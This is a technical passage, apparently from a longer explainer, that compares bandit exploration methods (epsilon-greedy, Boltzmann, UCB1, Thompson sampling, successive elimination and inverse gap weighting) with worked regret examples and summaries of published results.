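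Suppose the best action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the rival 50 per cent and each poor action 10 per cent, which gives the same gaps as before. D is 0.0204 for the rival and 0.551 for a poor action. Over a million steps, the bound requires about 680 trials of the rival and 25 of each poor action. The ratio is 27, close to the 25 that the 1/Δ² rule gives. The rule is less accurate when success rates are near 0 or 100 per cent. With rates of 90, 80 and 40 per cent, the gaps are the same but the ratio is only 17.

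The theorem shows how much of the loss from an extra action is unavoidable. In the example with success rates of 60, 50 and 10 per cent, trying the 10 per cent action 25 times loses about 13 successes. Every learner that satisfies the condition must lose about that many on each such action, unless it can learn about the action in some other way. If the action instead gets 680 trials, as many as the 50 per cent action, the loss is about 340 successes, of which 327 are avoidable. Methods based on upper confidence bounds keep the loss within a constant factor of the unavoidable amount, because they test each action according to its own record.

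With a thousand poor actions, even an ideal learner would therefore lose about 13,000 successes. No way of allocating trials can avoid this loss as long as the actions are unrelated. If trials of one action also give information about others, the theorem in this form no longer applies, and the loss can be much smaller.

### The 2002 experiments

Auer and colleagues tested their decaying rule on seven settings, three with two actions and four with ten. All rewards were 0 or 1. They compared the rule with two methods based on upper confidence bounds, measuring regret and the percentage of plays that went to the best action. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 plays each.

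A well-tuned decaying rule was almost always the best of the three methods. The two significant exceptions both had ten actions. Auer and colleagues attributed them to uniform exploration, which hurts performance when there are several inferior actions, "especially when their reward expectations differ a lot". The accounting by 1/Δ² can be used to check this explanation. The third column of the table shows the regret from giving every inferior action as many trials as the closest rival needs, divided by the necessary regret.

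| Best action | Other actions | Equal trials ÷ necessary regret | Well-tuned decaying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | best or close to it |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | best or close to it |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | best or close to it |
| 0.9 | nine at 0.6 | 1 | best or close to it |
| 0.9 | three each at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 | 3.3 | not the best |
| 0.9 | nine at 0.8 | 1 | best or close to it |
| 0.55 | nine at 0.45 | 1 | not the best |

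The explanation fits the setting with three levels of inferior action, the only one of the seven in which the gaps differ. The actions at 0.6 have a gap of 0.3 and need only a ninth as many trials as those at 0.8, but the rule gives them the same number. This equal treatment results in about three times the necessary regret.

That explanation does not fit the other exception, in which all nine inferior actions have a gap of 0.1. Those actions all need the same number of trials, so trying them equally often should waste no extra trials. The number of inferior actions cannot be the whole reason either, because the decaying rule did well over a wide range of values for c in the setting with nine actions at 0.8, where the gap is also 0.1.

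The two settings differ in noise, because outcomes are less predictable when success rates are near one half. By the Lai–Robbins formula, the learner needs about 2.2 times as many trials to tell 0.45 from 0.55 as to tell 0.8 from 0.9. Noise alone did not hurt the rule in the two-action setting with the same success rates, so the cause may be noise combined with many actions. The cause may instead be that the nine actions with equal averages have different records. Some of them will start with a run of failures, and a method that uses the records can choose those less often for a time, while the decaying rule keeps drawing them as often as the rest. The experiments cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

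Auer and colleagues also gave the decaying rule help that a designer would not normally have, by setting d to the true smallest gap in every setting. They searched for a good value of c in each setting separately, because no single value worked reasonably well in all seven. Performance deteriorated quickly away from the best value in every setting except the one with nine actions at 0.8. Regret grew in proportion to time if c was too small, and logarithmically but steeply if it was too large. The better of the two competing methods performed comparably to the well-tuned rule in most settings, and it does not require the designer to supply the gap.

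## Boltzmann exploration: random choice weighted by estimated value

Epsilon-greedy's random draws would waste fewer trials if they took account of the averages the learner has already collected. Boltzmann exploration, also known as softmax exploration, does this by choosing action i with probability

pᵢ = exp(mᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(mⱼ/τ)

where mᵢ is the average reward of action i so far and the sum runs over all K actions. The designer sets τ (tau), which researchers call the temperature because the formula comes from physics. At a very high temperature all the actions have nearly the same chance, and as τ approaches zero the learner almost always takes the greedy action.

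The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' averages. An action whose average is x below the greedy action's is e^(−x/τ) times as likely to be chosen. At a temperature τ of 0.1, this factor is 0.37 for a shortfall of 0.1 and 0.007 for a shortfall of 0.5.

This is a large improvement when a few actions look good and many look bad. Suppose the learner has accurate averages of 0.6 for the best action, 0.5 for a rival and 0.1 for each of a hundred poor actions. At a temperature of 0.05, it takes the best action on 88 per cent of steps, the rival on 12 per cent and all the poor actions together on 0.4 per cent. The rival gets 97 per cent of the non-greedy trials, compared with 1 per cent under epsilon-greedy. With the same number of non-greedy trials, epsilon-greedy would lose more than four times as much reward per step. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, a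 section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, recommends softmax because it lets the learner concentrate on finding out which of the promising actions is best.

### Two actions with the same average

In the earlier three-action example, the observed averages were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the second based on 1,000 trials and the third on only 5. At a temperature of 0.1, the Boltzmann probabilities are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The formula doesn't include trial counts, so it gives the same probability to the second action, which has practically no chance of being best, and the third, which has an 18 per cent chance. Half of the non-greedy trials are wasted, as before. Whenever all the non-greedy averages are equal, Boltzmann exploration is the same as epsilon-greedy with a different exploration rate, in this case 0.32.

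Weighting by value can be worse than not weighting. Suppose action 3 had succeeded once in its five trials instead of twice. It would still have a 4 per cent chance of being better than action 1, but its average would be 0.2, and the Boltzmann probabilities would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The learner would now try action 2 about seven times as often as action 3, although only action 3 could plausibly be better than action 1. Epsilon-greedy would try actions 2 and 3 equally often.

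An action's average reward helps predict how much reward will be lost by trying it. Boltzmann exploration ignores how uncertain that average is, which also affects how much can be learned from the trial. It is therefore still a form of dithering, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls undirected exploration. *DORA The Explorer* (2018) describes Boltzmann exploration as better informed than epsilon-greedy but still not directed towards gaining knowledge.

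### Temperature and the number of actions

With many actions, a learner using a fixed temperature can end up rarely choosing the best one. Suppose one action has an average of 0.6 and the other 999 have averages of 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, the best action is e² = 7.4 times as likely as any other single action, so the learner takes it only 7.4/(7.4 + 999) = 0.7 per cent of the time. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would take it 90 per cent of the time and lose about a tenth as much reward.

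*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026), a paper on models that select from a list of options, calls this effect softmax dilution. Copies of an inferior option are together more likely to be chosen than the best option once there are more than e^(gap/τ) of them, which here means at least eight.

To find the temperature that prevents dilution, let Δ be the gap between the best action and each of the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the best action's term gives

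p(best) = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−Δ/τ))

This equals one half when (K − 1)·e^(−Δ/τ) = 1, which gives τ = Δ/ln(K − 1). To keep it at one half as K grows, the temperature has to fall roughly as Δ/ln K. The table applies the formula to a gap of 0.2.

| Actions | Chance of taking the best at τ = 0.1 | τ for a 50% chance | τ for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 0.289 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.091 | 0.046 |
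| 100 | 7% | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.014 | 0.012 |

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves a more general version, in which the gaps may differ and Δ is the smallest. The distance between the softmax probabilities and always choosing the best item is at most 2(K − 1)·e^(−Δ/τ), and in the worst case the temperature must depend on the logarithm of K.

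The adjustment for K is small, since going from a thousand actions to a million only halves the temperature. Adjusting for the gap is harder, because the designer usually doesn't know it. A temperature of 0.029 suits a gap of 0.2, but if another action is only 0.01 worse than the best, the learner will choose it 71 per cent as often as the best. A lower temperature would make the learner favour the best action more strongly, but if the temperature drops before the learner's averages are reliable, its choices become almost purely greedy.

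### Why temperature schedules fail

The usual compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it as data accumulate. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues show in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) that this approach must meet two conflicting requirements, even with two actions.

The first requirement is that the temperature must fall fast enough. Even if the learner's averages are exactly right, it still takes the inferior action with probability of about e^(−Δ/τ). For regret to grow only logarithmically, this probability must fall about as fast as 1/t, so the temperature at step t can be no higher than roughly Δ/ln t. At twice that temperature, the probability is about 1/√t, which adds up to about 2,000 trials of the inferior action over a million steps instead of about 14.

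The temperature must also fall slowly enough for the learner to recover from bad luck. In an example from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, one action always returns 0.5 and the other succeeds with a probability slightly above one half, say 0.6. The learner tries each action once. In 40 per cent of runs, the better action fails on its first trial, so its average is 0. If the temperature is 0.1/ln t, as the gap of 0.1 requires, the learner then tries the better action at step t with probability 1/(1 + t⁵). From step 3 onwards, these probabilities add up to less than 0.6 per cent, so in almost 40 per cent of all runs the learner never tries the better action again and loses an average of 0.1 on every later step.

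The same thing can happen whenever the temperature stays below 1/(c·ln t) for some c above 2, because the probabilities of returning to the unlucky action then have a finite sum. Meeting the first requirement takes a temperature of about Δ/ln t, which is below this limit whenever the gap Δ is smaller than one half. A steadily falling temperature chosen without knowledge of the problem will therefore be too high for some problems or too low for others.

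Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues find a schedule with logarithmic regret. It holds the temperature at 1 for the first 16eK·ln T/Δ² steps and then drops it to Δ/ln(tΔ²). With rewards between 0 and 1, no action is more than e times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, so the opening phase is close to uniform exploration. For ten actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, it lasts about 600,000 steps. A shorter phase would probably work in practice, since constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but the designer still has to know both the gap and the horizon. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call this schedule non-monotone, although its temperature never rises. It differs from the schedules that fail in that the length of its opening phase depends on Δ and T. The researchers conclude that the standard Boltzmann rule is no more effective at limiting regret than epsilon-greedy.

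The negative result applies to the Boltzmann rule with plain averages. *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 1998) shows that variants of both epsilon-greedy and the Boltzmann rule have regret of at most a + b·log T + c·log² T. For problems with sequences of decisions, *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret of Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature, but the bound approaches linear growth when gaps are small. Mixing in a shrinking share of uniform exploration gives a bound close to N^(9/10) after N steps, whatever the gap.

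### Where the plain rule does well

Boltzmann exploration has nevertheless done well in experiments. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, compared six methods on problems with 2, 5, 10 and 50 actions, with true average rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 steps, Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature had the lowest regret in most settings, with epsilon-greedy close behind. When rewards were very noisy and there were at most ten actions, Boltzmann exploration came second to a method based on upper confidence bounds.

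These results depend on tuning the temperature separately for each setting. With ten actions and very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01), the best temperature tested was 0.001, with a regret of 4.2. With a standard deviation of 1, the best was 0.05, and using that temperature in the low-noise setting raised the regret to 19.9. A temperature of 0.001 is almost purely greedy, because the top two of ten random averages typically differ by about 0.09, which leaves the second action practically no chance of being chosen. Most of the exploration probably came from the starting values. Kuleshov and Precup started every action with an average of 1, which makes untried actions look attractive.

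A recent theoretical result shows a clearer advantage for Boltzmann exploration, but only when many actions are good. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, study a learner that tries each of K actions once and then uses Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature. Each action's success probability is drawn from a distribution in which the chance of being within x of 1 is roughly proportional to x. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten of a thousand actions succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Averaged over such problems, the learner's regret after T trials is of order K + T/K, ignoring logarithmic factors. When K is about √T, the regret is of order √T, which is close to the best possible.

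Boltzmann exploration still ignores uncertainty here, but its mistakes lose little reward. When it departs from the greedy action, it usually picks another that is nearly as good, and if it wrongly abandons one good action, others remain. The purely greedy learner achieves the same rate, so the random choices are more harmless than useful. Overman and Bayati offer the result as a simplified explanation of why some training methods for language models work without tracking uncertainty, which is that the model already produces correct answers often enough for training to reinforce them. The result depends on having many good actions, so it does not apply to a problem with one action at 0.6 and 999 at 0.4.

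### Scaling the noise by the trial count

The repair that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose starts from another way to carry out the Boltzmann rule. The learner draws a random number Zᵢ for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and takes the action with the highest value of

mᵢ + τ·Zᵢ

This produces exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. It also makes the fault easy to see, because the noise is as large for an action with a thousand trials as for one with five. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace τ with C/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of trials of action i and C is a constant, so that the noise shrinks at the same rate as the uncertainty in the average. They call this method Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration.

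For rewards between 0 and 1, they recommend C = 1/2. In the three-action example, the noise then has a scale of 0.016 for actions 1 and 2 and 0.22 for action 3. With standard Gumbel noise, the learner takes action 3 on about a third of steps and action 2 on about one step in 460,000.

The learner does not need to know the gaps or the horizon, and its regret is at most of order log² T/Δᵢ, summed over the inferior actions. This bound has one more logarithmic factor than the bounds for methods based on upper confidence bounds, because of the shape of the noise's tail. After n trials, the chance that the noise raises an inferior action's estimate by a third of its gap is roughly e^(−Δ√n/(3C)). Reducing this chance to 1/T takes n = 9C²·ln² T/Δ² trials, whereas with thinner-tailed noise the number would be proportional to ln T. Across all problems, the regret is at most of order √(KT)·log K, and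 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the factor log K cannot be removed.

They tested the method over a million steps with ten actions, one succeeding 51 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Some versions of standard Boltzmann exploration did reasonably well if the constant in their schedule happened to fit the problem. When they set the first 5,000 rewards of the best action to zero, all the standard versions failed to identify it, while Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration and the upper-confidence-bound method still performed well. Chance would almost never produce such a long run of failures, so the test exaggerates the danger. However, the two-action example shows that a single early failure can be enough to cause the same problem.

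A simpler formula, from Odalric-Ambrym Maillard's 2013 doctoral thesis, gives the probabilities directly. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, present it as a correction to Boltzmann exploration. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of action i is proportional to

exp(−2nᵢ·dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the amount by which its average falls short of the highest one. In the three-action example, the weights are 1, e^(−80) and e^(−0.4), so the probabilities are 0.60, practically 0 and 0.40. Over a long run the regret bound matches the best possible rate for rewards with normally distributed noise, without the extra logarithm. Knowing the exact probabilities also makes it easier to use the recorded data to estimate how a different method would have performed.

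Because the formula includes the trial count, the learner doesn't need to set a temperature for large K either. With one action at 0.6 and 999 at 0.4, the best action has an even chance of being chosen once the others have about 86 trials each, compared with 27 each when there are ten actions. The number of trials each action needs now grows with the logarithm of K, and the learner doesn't have to know the gap in advance. The formula above is the one to use, because the simplified version in Bian and Jun's conclusion omits nᵢ and would again treat actions 2 and 3 alike.

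### The cost of computing the probabilities

Epsilon-greedy can draw a random action equally quickly from a list of any length, but Boltzmann exploration normally has to compute a weight for every action first. Bendada, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Action Sets with Hyperspherical Embeddings using von Mises-Fisher Sampling*, consider this impractical for a music service with millions of songs, where the weights change after each song a listener hears. YouTube's video recommender retrieves a small set of candidates and applies the Boltzmann formula only to those, so it never explores anything outside that set. Bendada and colleagues developed a method for the streaming service Deezer that approximates the Boltzmann probabilities without computing them all.

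The full computation is not always necessary. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) stores the weights in a balanced binary tree, in which each node also holds the total weight of the branch to its left. Building the tree takes time proportional to K, but each draw takes only about log K operations. This suits a learner that updates one average at a time, but it is less useful when the temperature or the context changes, because every weight then changes. Some models compute each score as the dot product of a vector for the situation and a vector for the action. For these models, *Fast Amortized Inference and Learning in Log-linear Models* (2017) gives a method that draws from the exact distribution in about √K operations. The method uses a search index to find the highest-scoring actions and generates Gumbel noise for the remaining actions only where that noise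 could be large enough to change which action is chosen.

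## Methods that stop trying implausible actions

Several methods stop, or nearly stop, trying poor actions by taking into account how many trials each action's average reward is based on. Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration ignore this count. Each of these methods needs something that epsilon-greedy doesn't, such as a confidence interval or a prior. Inverse gap weighting also ignores the count, but it still tries poor actions less often than good ones.

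### Successive elimination

Successive elimination starts with all K actions on an active list and repeats two steps:

1. It tries every active action once.
2. It removes an action if that action's confidence interval lies entirely below the interval of another active action.

When only one action is left, the learner takes it for the rest of the run.

All the active actions have had the same number of trials, so their intervals are equally wide. Slivkins uses an interval that extends √(2 ln T / n) to either side of the average, so two intervals separate when the averages differ by twice that distance. For an action with gap Δ, this typically happens after 8 ln T / Δ² trials. Over a million steps, that is about 440 trials for a gap of 0.5 and 44,000 for a gap of 0.05.

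In the earlier problem with a hundred actions, one rival has a gap of 0.05 and 98 poor actions have gaps of 0.5. Elimination removes the poor actions after about 44,000 steps and the rival after another 88,000, for a total loss of about 24,000. The earlier rough figure of 220 left out the constant and the logarithm. If every action needed as many trials as the rival, testing would take 4.4 million steps, more than four times the length of the run.

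Because testing ends once the results separate the actions, regret grows more slowly with T than it does under a fixed exploration schedule. Slivkins shows this for two actions. If their confidence intervals still overlap after t steps, the gap between their mean rewards is at most of order √(log T / t), because a larger gap would have separated the intervals. Losing that much on each of t steps adds up to regret of order √(t log T), compared with T^(2/3) for a learner that explores for a set period and then commits.

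The best action stays on the list as long as every interval contains the true average of its action. The top of the best action's interval is then at least its true average, μ*, and the bottom of every other interval is at most μ*, so the best action's interval cannot lie entirely below another. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) puts the chance of eliminating the best action below 2K/T². For a hundred actions (K) and a million steps (T), this bound is one in five billion.

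To set the interval width, the designer has to know the range of the rewards and, in this version, the horizon. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (2015) gives a version that replaces the horizon with an error probability the designer chooses. In another version, from the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the learner drops actions only at the end of a phase. Each phase gives the surviving actions about four times as many trials as the one before and halves the shortfall at which an action is dropped. A run of a million steps needs only nine phases, which is convenient when results arrive in batches.

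### Upper confidence bounds

Elimination gives a doubtful action as many trials as the one that looks best, for as long as both are on the list. UCB1, one of the methods that Auer and colleagues proposed in 2002, moves most trials to the better action much sooner. It tries each action once, and from then on it takes, at step t, the action with the highest value of

mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where mᵢ is the action's average reward so far and nᵢ its number of trials. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with every trial of the action. An action can therefore have a high score because it has done well or because the learner has rarely tried it.

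In the three-action example, where actions 1 and 2 have a thousand trials each and action 3 only five, the scores are 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so UCB1 takes action 3. If action 3 keeps succeeding 40 per cent of the time, its score falls to the level of action 1's after about 140 more trials. Action 2 gets no trials in the meantime. Its bonus grows with ln t, but so slowly that the learner would not try it again until about step 500 million. UCB1 therefore stops trying action 2 in practice, although, as *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) points out, it never removes an action from the set.

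Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1 tries an inferior action at most 8 ln T / Δ² times on average, plus a constant of about 4.3. The argument is that an inferior action can have the highest score only if at least one of the following is true:

1. The best action's average is below its true value by at least its bonus.
2. The inferior action's average is above its true value by at least its bonus.
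3. The gap is smaller than twice the inferior action's bonus.

If none of these three events occurs, the best action's score is above μ* and the inferior action's score is below μ*. For any particular trial counts, each of the first two events has probability at most 1/t⁴. Over all possible counts and all steps, these probabilities sum to at most π²/3, or about 3.3, however long the run. The third event becomes impossible once the inferior action has been tried 8 ln T / Δ² times, because twice its bonus is then no larger than the gap Δ.

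Elimination typically needs 8 ln T / Δ² trials of an inferior action, which is only an upper limit for UCB1. UCB1 soon tries the best action so often that the best action's bonus almost disappears. It then stops choosing an inferior action once that action's bonus falls below the gap, after about 2 ln T / Δ² trials, a quarter as many. This is consistent with *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), which reports that successive elimination has a larger regret than UCB1 or Thompson sampling by a constant factor.

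UCB1 still tests more than it has to. With success rates of 60, 50 and 10 per cent and a million steps, it typically tries the 50 per cent action about 2,800 times and the 10 per cent action about 110 times. The Lai–Robbins minimum is 680 and 25. Auer and colleagues describe two refinements:

- UCB2 plays its chosen action in blocks that grow longer each time. This brings the constant 8 in the bound as close to 1/2 as the designer likes, at the price of a larger fixed cost.
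- UCB1-Tuned, the better of the two competing methods in the 2002 experiments, uses each action's observed variance to set its bonus. An ad with a click rate of 2 per cent has a variance of about 0.02, far below the 0.25 that is possible for rewards between 0 and 1, so its bonus can be much smaller. Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for this version.

UCB1 needs the range of the rewards but neither the horizon nor the gaps. Its worst-case regret is also lower than epsilon-greedy's. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true mean rewards, the chosen action is worse than the best by at most twice its bonus, because otherwise the best action would have had the higher score. Foster and Rakhlin add up these bonuses over the run. For an action with nᵢ trials, 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√nᵢ is about 2√nᵢ, and the total over K actions is largest when each has T/K trials. The regret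 is therefore at most of order √(KT log T), compared with epsilon-greedy's bound of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses random draws to balance trials between actions. For rewards that are either a success or a failure, Russo and colleagues give an algorithm in which the learner keeps two numbers, a and b, for each action. Both start at 1, which treats all success rates as equally likely. On every step, the learner does the following:

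1. For each action, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(a, b), the posterior for that action's success rate.
2. It takes the action with the largest draw.
3. It adds 1 to that action's a after a success, or to its b after a failure.

If the learner used the mean a/(a + b) in step 1 instead of a random draw, it would be purely greedy. The draw is a possible value of the action's success rate, so it hardly varies for an action with a thousand trials. Russo and colleagues warn that the draw is commonly misread as a simulated success or failure.

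Drawing from the posteriors in this way gives each action a share of the trials equal to its chance of being best. In the three-action example, action 3's share was 18 per cent. If action 3 has 20 successes after 50 trials, its average is still 40 per cent, but its share drops to about 0.2 per cent. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would still give it 3.3 per cent.

Thompson sampling requires a prior for each action and a way to draw samples from the posterior. Updating the posterior is trivial when two numbers describe it, but the exact posterior for a neural network is impractical to compute, so designers use approximations such as the ensemble sampling described earlier. Thompson sampling does not require the designer to specify a horizon, gap or exploration rate.

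Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over problems drawn from the prior, is at most √(KT log K). Foster and Rakhlin prove a simplified version by showing that the expected loss on each step is at most of order √(K·I), where I is the amount of information the reward is expected to provide about the problem. A learner that keeps losing a lot must therefore also learn a lot, and the amount left to learn is limited. The proof assumes that the prior is correct. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Thompson Sampling with Less Exploration is Fast and Optimal*, prove a bound of the same order for every fixed problem when rewards follow one of four common distributions, including success or failure. They also show that, over a long enough run, the regret matches the Lai–Robbins minimum.

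### Inverse gap weighting

Many models predict a reward for each action but give no reliable measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Inverse gap weighting, which Abe and Long introduced in 1999, works with such predictions directly. It takes each non-greedy action with probability

pᵢ = 1 / (K + γ·gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the estimated gap, the amount by which the action's prediction falls short of the greedy action's. The greedy action gets the remaining probability. The designer sets γ (gamma). At γ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and a larger γ makes the choice greedier.

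Suppose there are 100 actions, and the learner correctly estimates the value of the greedy action at 0.6, the second-best action at 0.55 and the other 98 at 0.1. The table compares inverse gap weighting with epsilon-greedy, with ε set so that both methods try the second-best action equally often.

| γ | Trials of the rival | Trials of each poor action | Loss per step | ε with the same trials of the rival | Its loss per step |
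|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 150 steps | 1 in 600 | 0.082 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 5,100 | 0.0097 | 0.17 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 50,100 | 0.0010 | 0.02 | 0.0096 |

With the common setting ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy tries each non-greedy action once every 1,000 steps on average and loses 0.049 per step. Inverse gap weighting with γ = 10,000 tries the rival more often than epsilon-greedy does, but loses only a fifth as much per step.

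Inverse gap weighting loses less than epsilon-greedy because its formula limits the expected loss on each action. The learner tries an action with estimated gap g with probability 1/(K + γg) and loses g when it does, so the expected loss on that action is below 1/γ per step, however large the gap. Under epsilon-greedy, the expected loss on an action is εg/K, which grows in proportion to the gap. Inverse gap weighting still tests poor actions more than necessary. The rival's gap is a tenth of the poor actions' gap, so by the 1/Δ² rule it needs about a hundred times as many trials as each of them, but the formula never gives it more than ten times as many.

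#### How it works without confidence intervals

Like Boltzmann exploration, the formula does not use trial counts, so it would give actions 2 and 3 in the three-action example the same probability. But its probabilities fall much more slowly as the estimated gap grows, which avoids Boltzmann exploration's worst problem. In the earlier two-action example, Boltzmann exploration almost never returned to the better action after one early failure. Inverse gap weighting with γ = 1,000 would still try that action about once in 500 steps.

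This slow decline is enough to catch costly mistakes. Suppose the greedy action's estimate is right, but another action is better by y even though its estimate is lower by x. The learner loses y on each greedy step. It tries the better action with probability 1/(K + γx), and each time its prediction is wrong by x + y. The expected squared error per step is therefore at least

(x + y)² / (K + γx)

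If y is greater than K/γ, then K is less than γy, so this expression is greater than (x + y)²/(γy + γx) = (x + y)/γ. Multiplied by γ, the expression is greater than x + y, which is at least y. The loss y is therefore always less than K/γ plus γ times the expected squared error. A wrong estimate can cause a large loss only if the learner also makes large prediction errors on the actions it takes, and the learner can use those errors to correct its model.

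Exploration adds less than K/γ per step when the estimates are right. For slightly different probabilities, Foster and Rakhlin prove that the total regret over T steps is at most

KT/γ + γE

where E is the sum of the expected squared errors over the run. The two terms are equal when γ = √(KT/E), and the regret is then at most 2√(KTE). If the learner chooses among N candidate models, one of which is correct, a good regression method keeps E to about log N even over a very long run. Regret then grows as √T. With a hundred actions, a million steps and E = 10, the best γ is about 3,200.

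Epsilon-greedy only achieves regret of order T^(2/3) because it guarantees every action the same minimum probability, which can add up to ε to the expected regret on every step. Inverse gap weighting gives high probabilities only to actions with small estimated gaps, which lose little reward if the estimates are right. It rarely tries actions with large estimated gaps, but if one of those estimates is badly wrong, a few trials produce a large squared error.

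Foster and Rakhlin's *Beyond UCB* (2020) combined this rule with a regression model to create SquareCB, a method for contextual bandits. The designer can use any regression method, including a neural network, whereas methods based on upper confidence bounds can fail for models more complicated than linear ones. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies that have deployed SquareCB or its weighting rule.

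#### Combining it with elimination

Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, add elimination to inverse gap weighting. Their method, AdaCB, keeps every model whose squared error on past data is close to the lowest. For each new user, it considers only the actions that at least one of these models predicts to be best. It gives all other actions zero probability and replaces K in the formula with the number of actions that remain.

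AdaCB also adjusts γ. In one version, when the best action is still in doubt for only a few users, it explores more on those users, because this affects only a small part of the traffic. Its regret grows as √T in the worst case, but only logarithmically when the best action is always clearly better than the others and nearly optimal policies disagree on few users. Without some limit on this disagreement, no method can guarantee such low regret for every set of models, because two policies that differ only on very rare users are hard to tell apart, however large the gaps between actions are.

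### Two repairs of epsilon-greedy

A designer who wants to keep the structure of epsilon-greedy can change which actions receive its random trials. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, do this with a method they call active epsilon-greedy. For each new user, it carries out three steps:

1. For every action, it finds the policy with the lowest estimated loss on past data among the policies that would take this action for this user.
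2. It compares that policy's loss with the loss of the best policy overall. If the difference is below a threshold, the action counts as plausible.
3. It takes each plausible non-greedy action with probability ε/K and gives all the remaining probability to the greedy action.

The threshold shrinks as data accumulate. Leaving out constants, it is √(K log t / (εt)) plus the square of that quantity. Here, εt/K is roughly the number of random trials an action has had after t steps if it has always been plausible.

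This repair stops the learner from testing implausible actions but does not make it test plausible ones more often, because a plausible action keeps the same probability of ε/K. Once the method has ruled out action 2 in the three-action example, it takes action 3 on 3.3 per cent of steps, as before, and action 1 on the other 96.7 per cent. The learner could instead divide the whole of ε among the plausible actions to test them more often, but the analysis by Bietti and colleagues does not cover that version.

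Under favourable conditions, the regret is of order T^(1/3) instead of T^(2/3). It can even stay below a constant if every inferior policy is worse than the best by some minimum amount. In the worst case it is still of order T^(2/3), because the method may be unable to rule anything out. The theoretical threshold also appears to be too cautious for practical use. In their experiments, Bietti and colleagues multiplied the expression K log t / (εt) by a tunable constant, and the default value that they selected was one millionth. (Their practical test only approximates the comparison in step 2, so the constant does not have quite the same meaning as in the theory.)

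Jin and colleagues replace the uniform draw with Thompson sampling. In the simplest description of their method, called epsilon-exploring Thompson sampling, the learner follows Thompson sampling with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest average. The detailed algorithm makes the random choice separately for each action. With probability ε, an action's score is a draw from its posterior, and otherwise it is the action's average. The learner then takes the action with the highest score.

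With ε = 1/3 in the three-action example, action 3 gets about 6 per cent of the steps and action 2 almost none. Epsilon-greedy with the same ε would give each of them 11 per cent.

Jin and colleagues recommend ε = 1/K, so that on average only one action per step has a random score. Their worst-case regret bound is proportional to √(KT·(1 + ln(Kε))). The factor 1 + ln(Kε) falls from 1 + ln K in ordinary Thompson sampling (ε = 1) to 1 at ε = 1/K, which makes the bound of order √(KT), the best possible. Over a long run, the regret at ε = 1/K also matches the Lai–Robbins minimum. The smaller ε probably helps because the highest of many random draws tends to be well above the true values, so ordinary Thompson sampling with many similar actions often picks one only because it had a lucky draw.

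In simulations of 10,000 steps with 10 and 50 actions, epsilon-exploring Thompson sampling had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling for all four reward distributions. It was also faster, because it makes far fewer random draws. With 50 actions and success-or-failure rewards, a run took 0.27 seconds instead of 0.98. It still needs a posterior for every action, so it is no easier than the ordinary version to apply to a neural network.

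### When a method writes off the best action

Epsilon-greedy wastes trials on poor actions, but those trials also protect it against mistakes in the learner's assumptions. A method that has stopped trying an action gets no more data about it, so it cannot correct the error if it stopped too early.

The loss from mistakenly eliminating the best action grows with the number of steps remaining. *The multi-armed bandit problem with covariates* (2011) counts this loss as a separate part of the regret in its analysis of successive elimination. If the best remaining action has a gap of 0.1 and 900,000 steps are left, the loss is 90,000. A 1 per cent chance of this error therefore adds 900 to expected regret, while a one-in-a-billion chance adds practically nothing.

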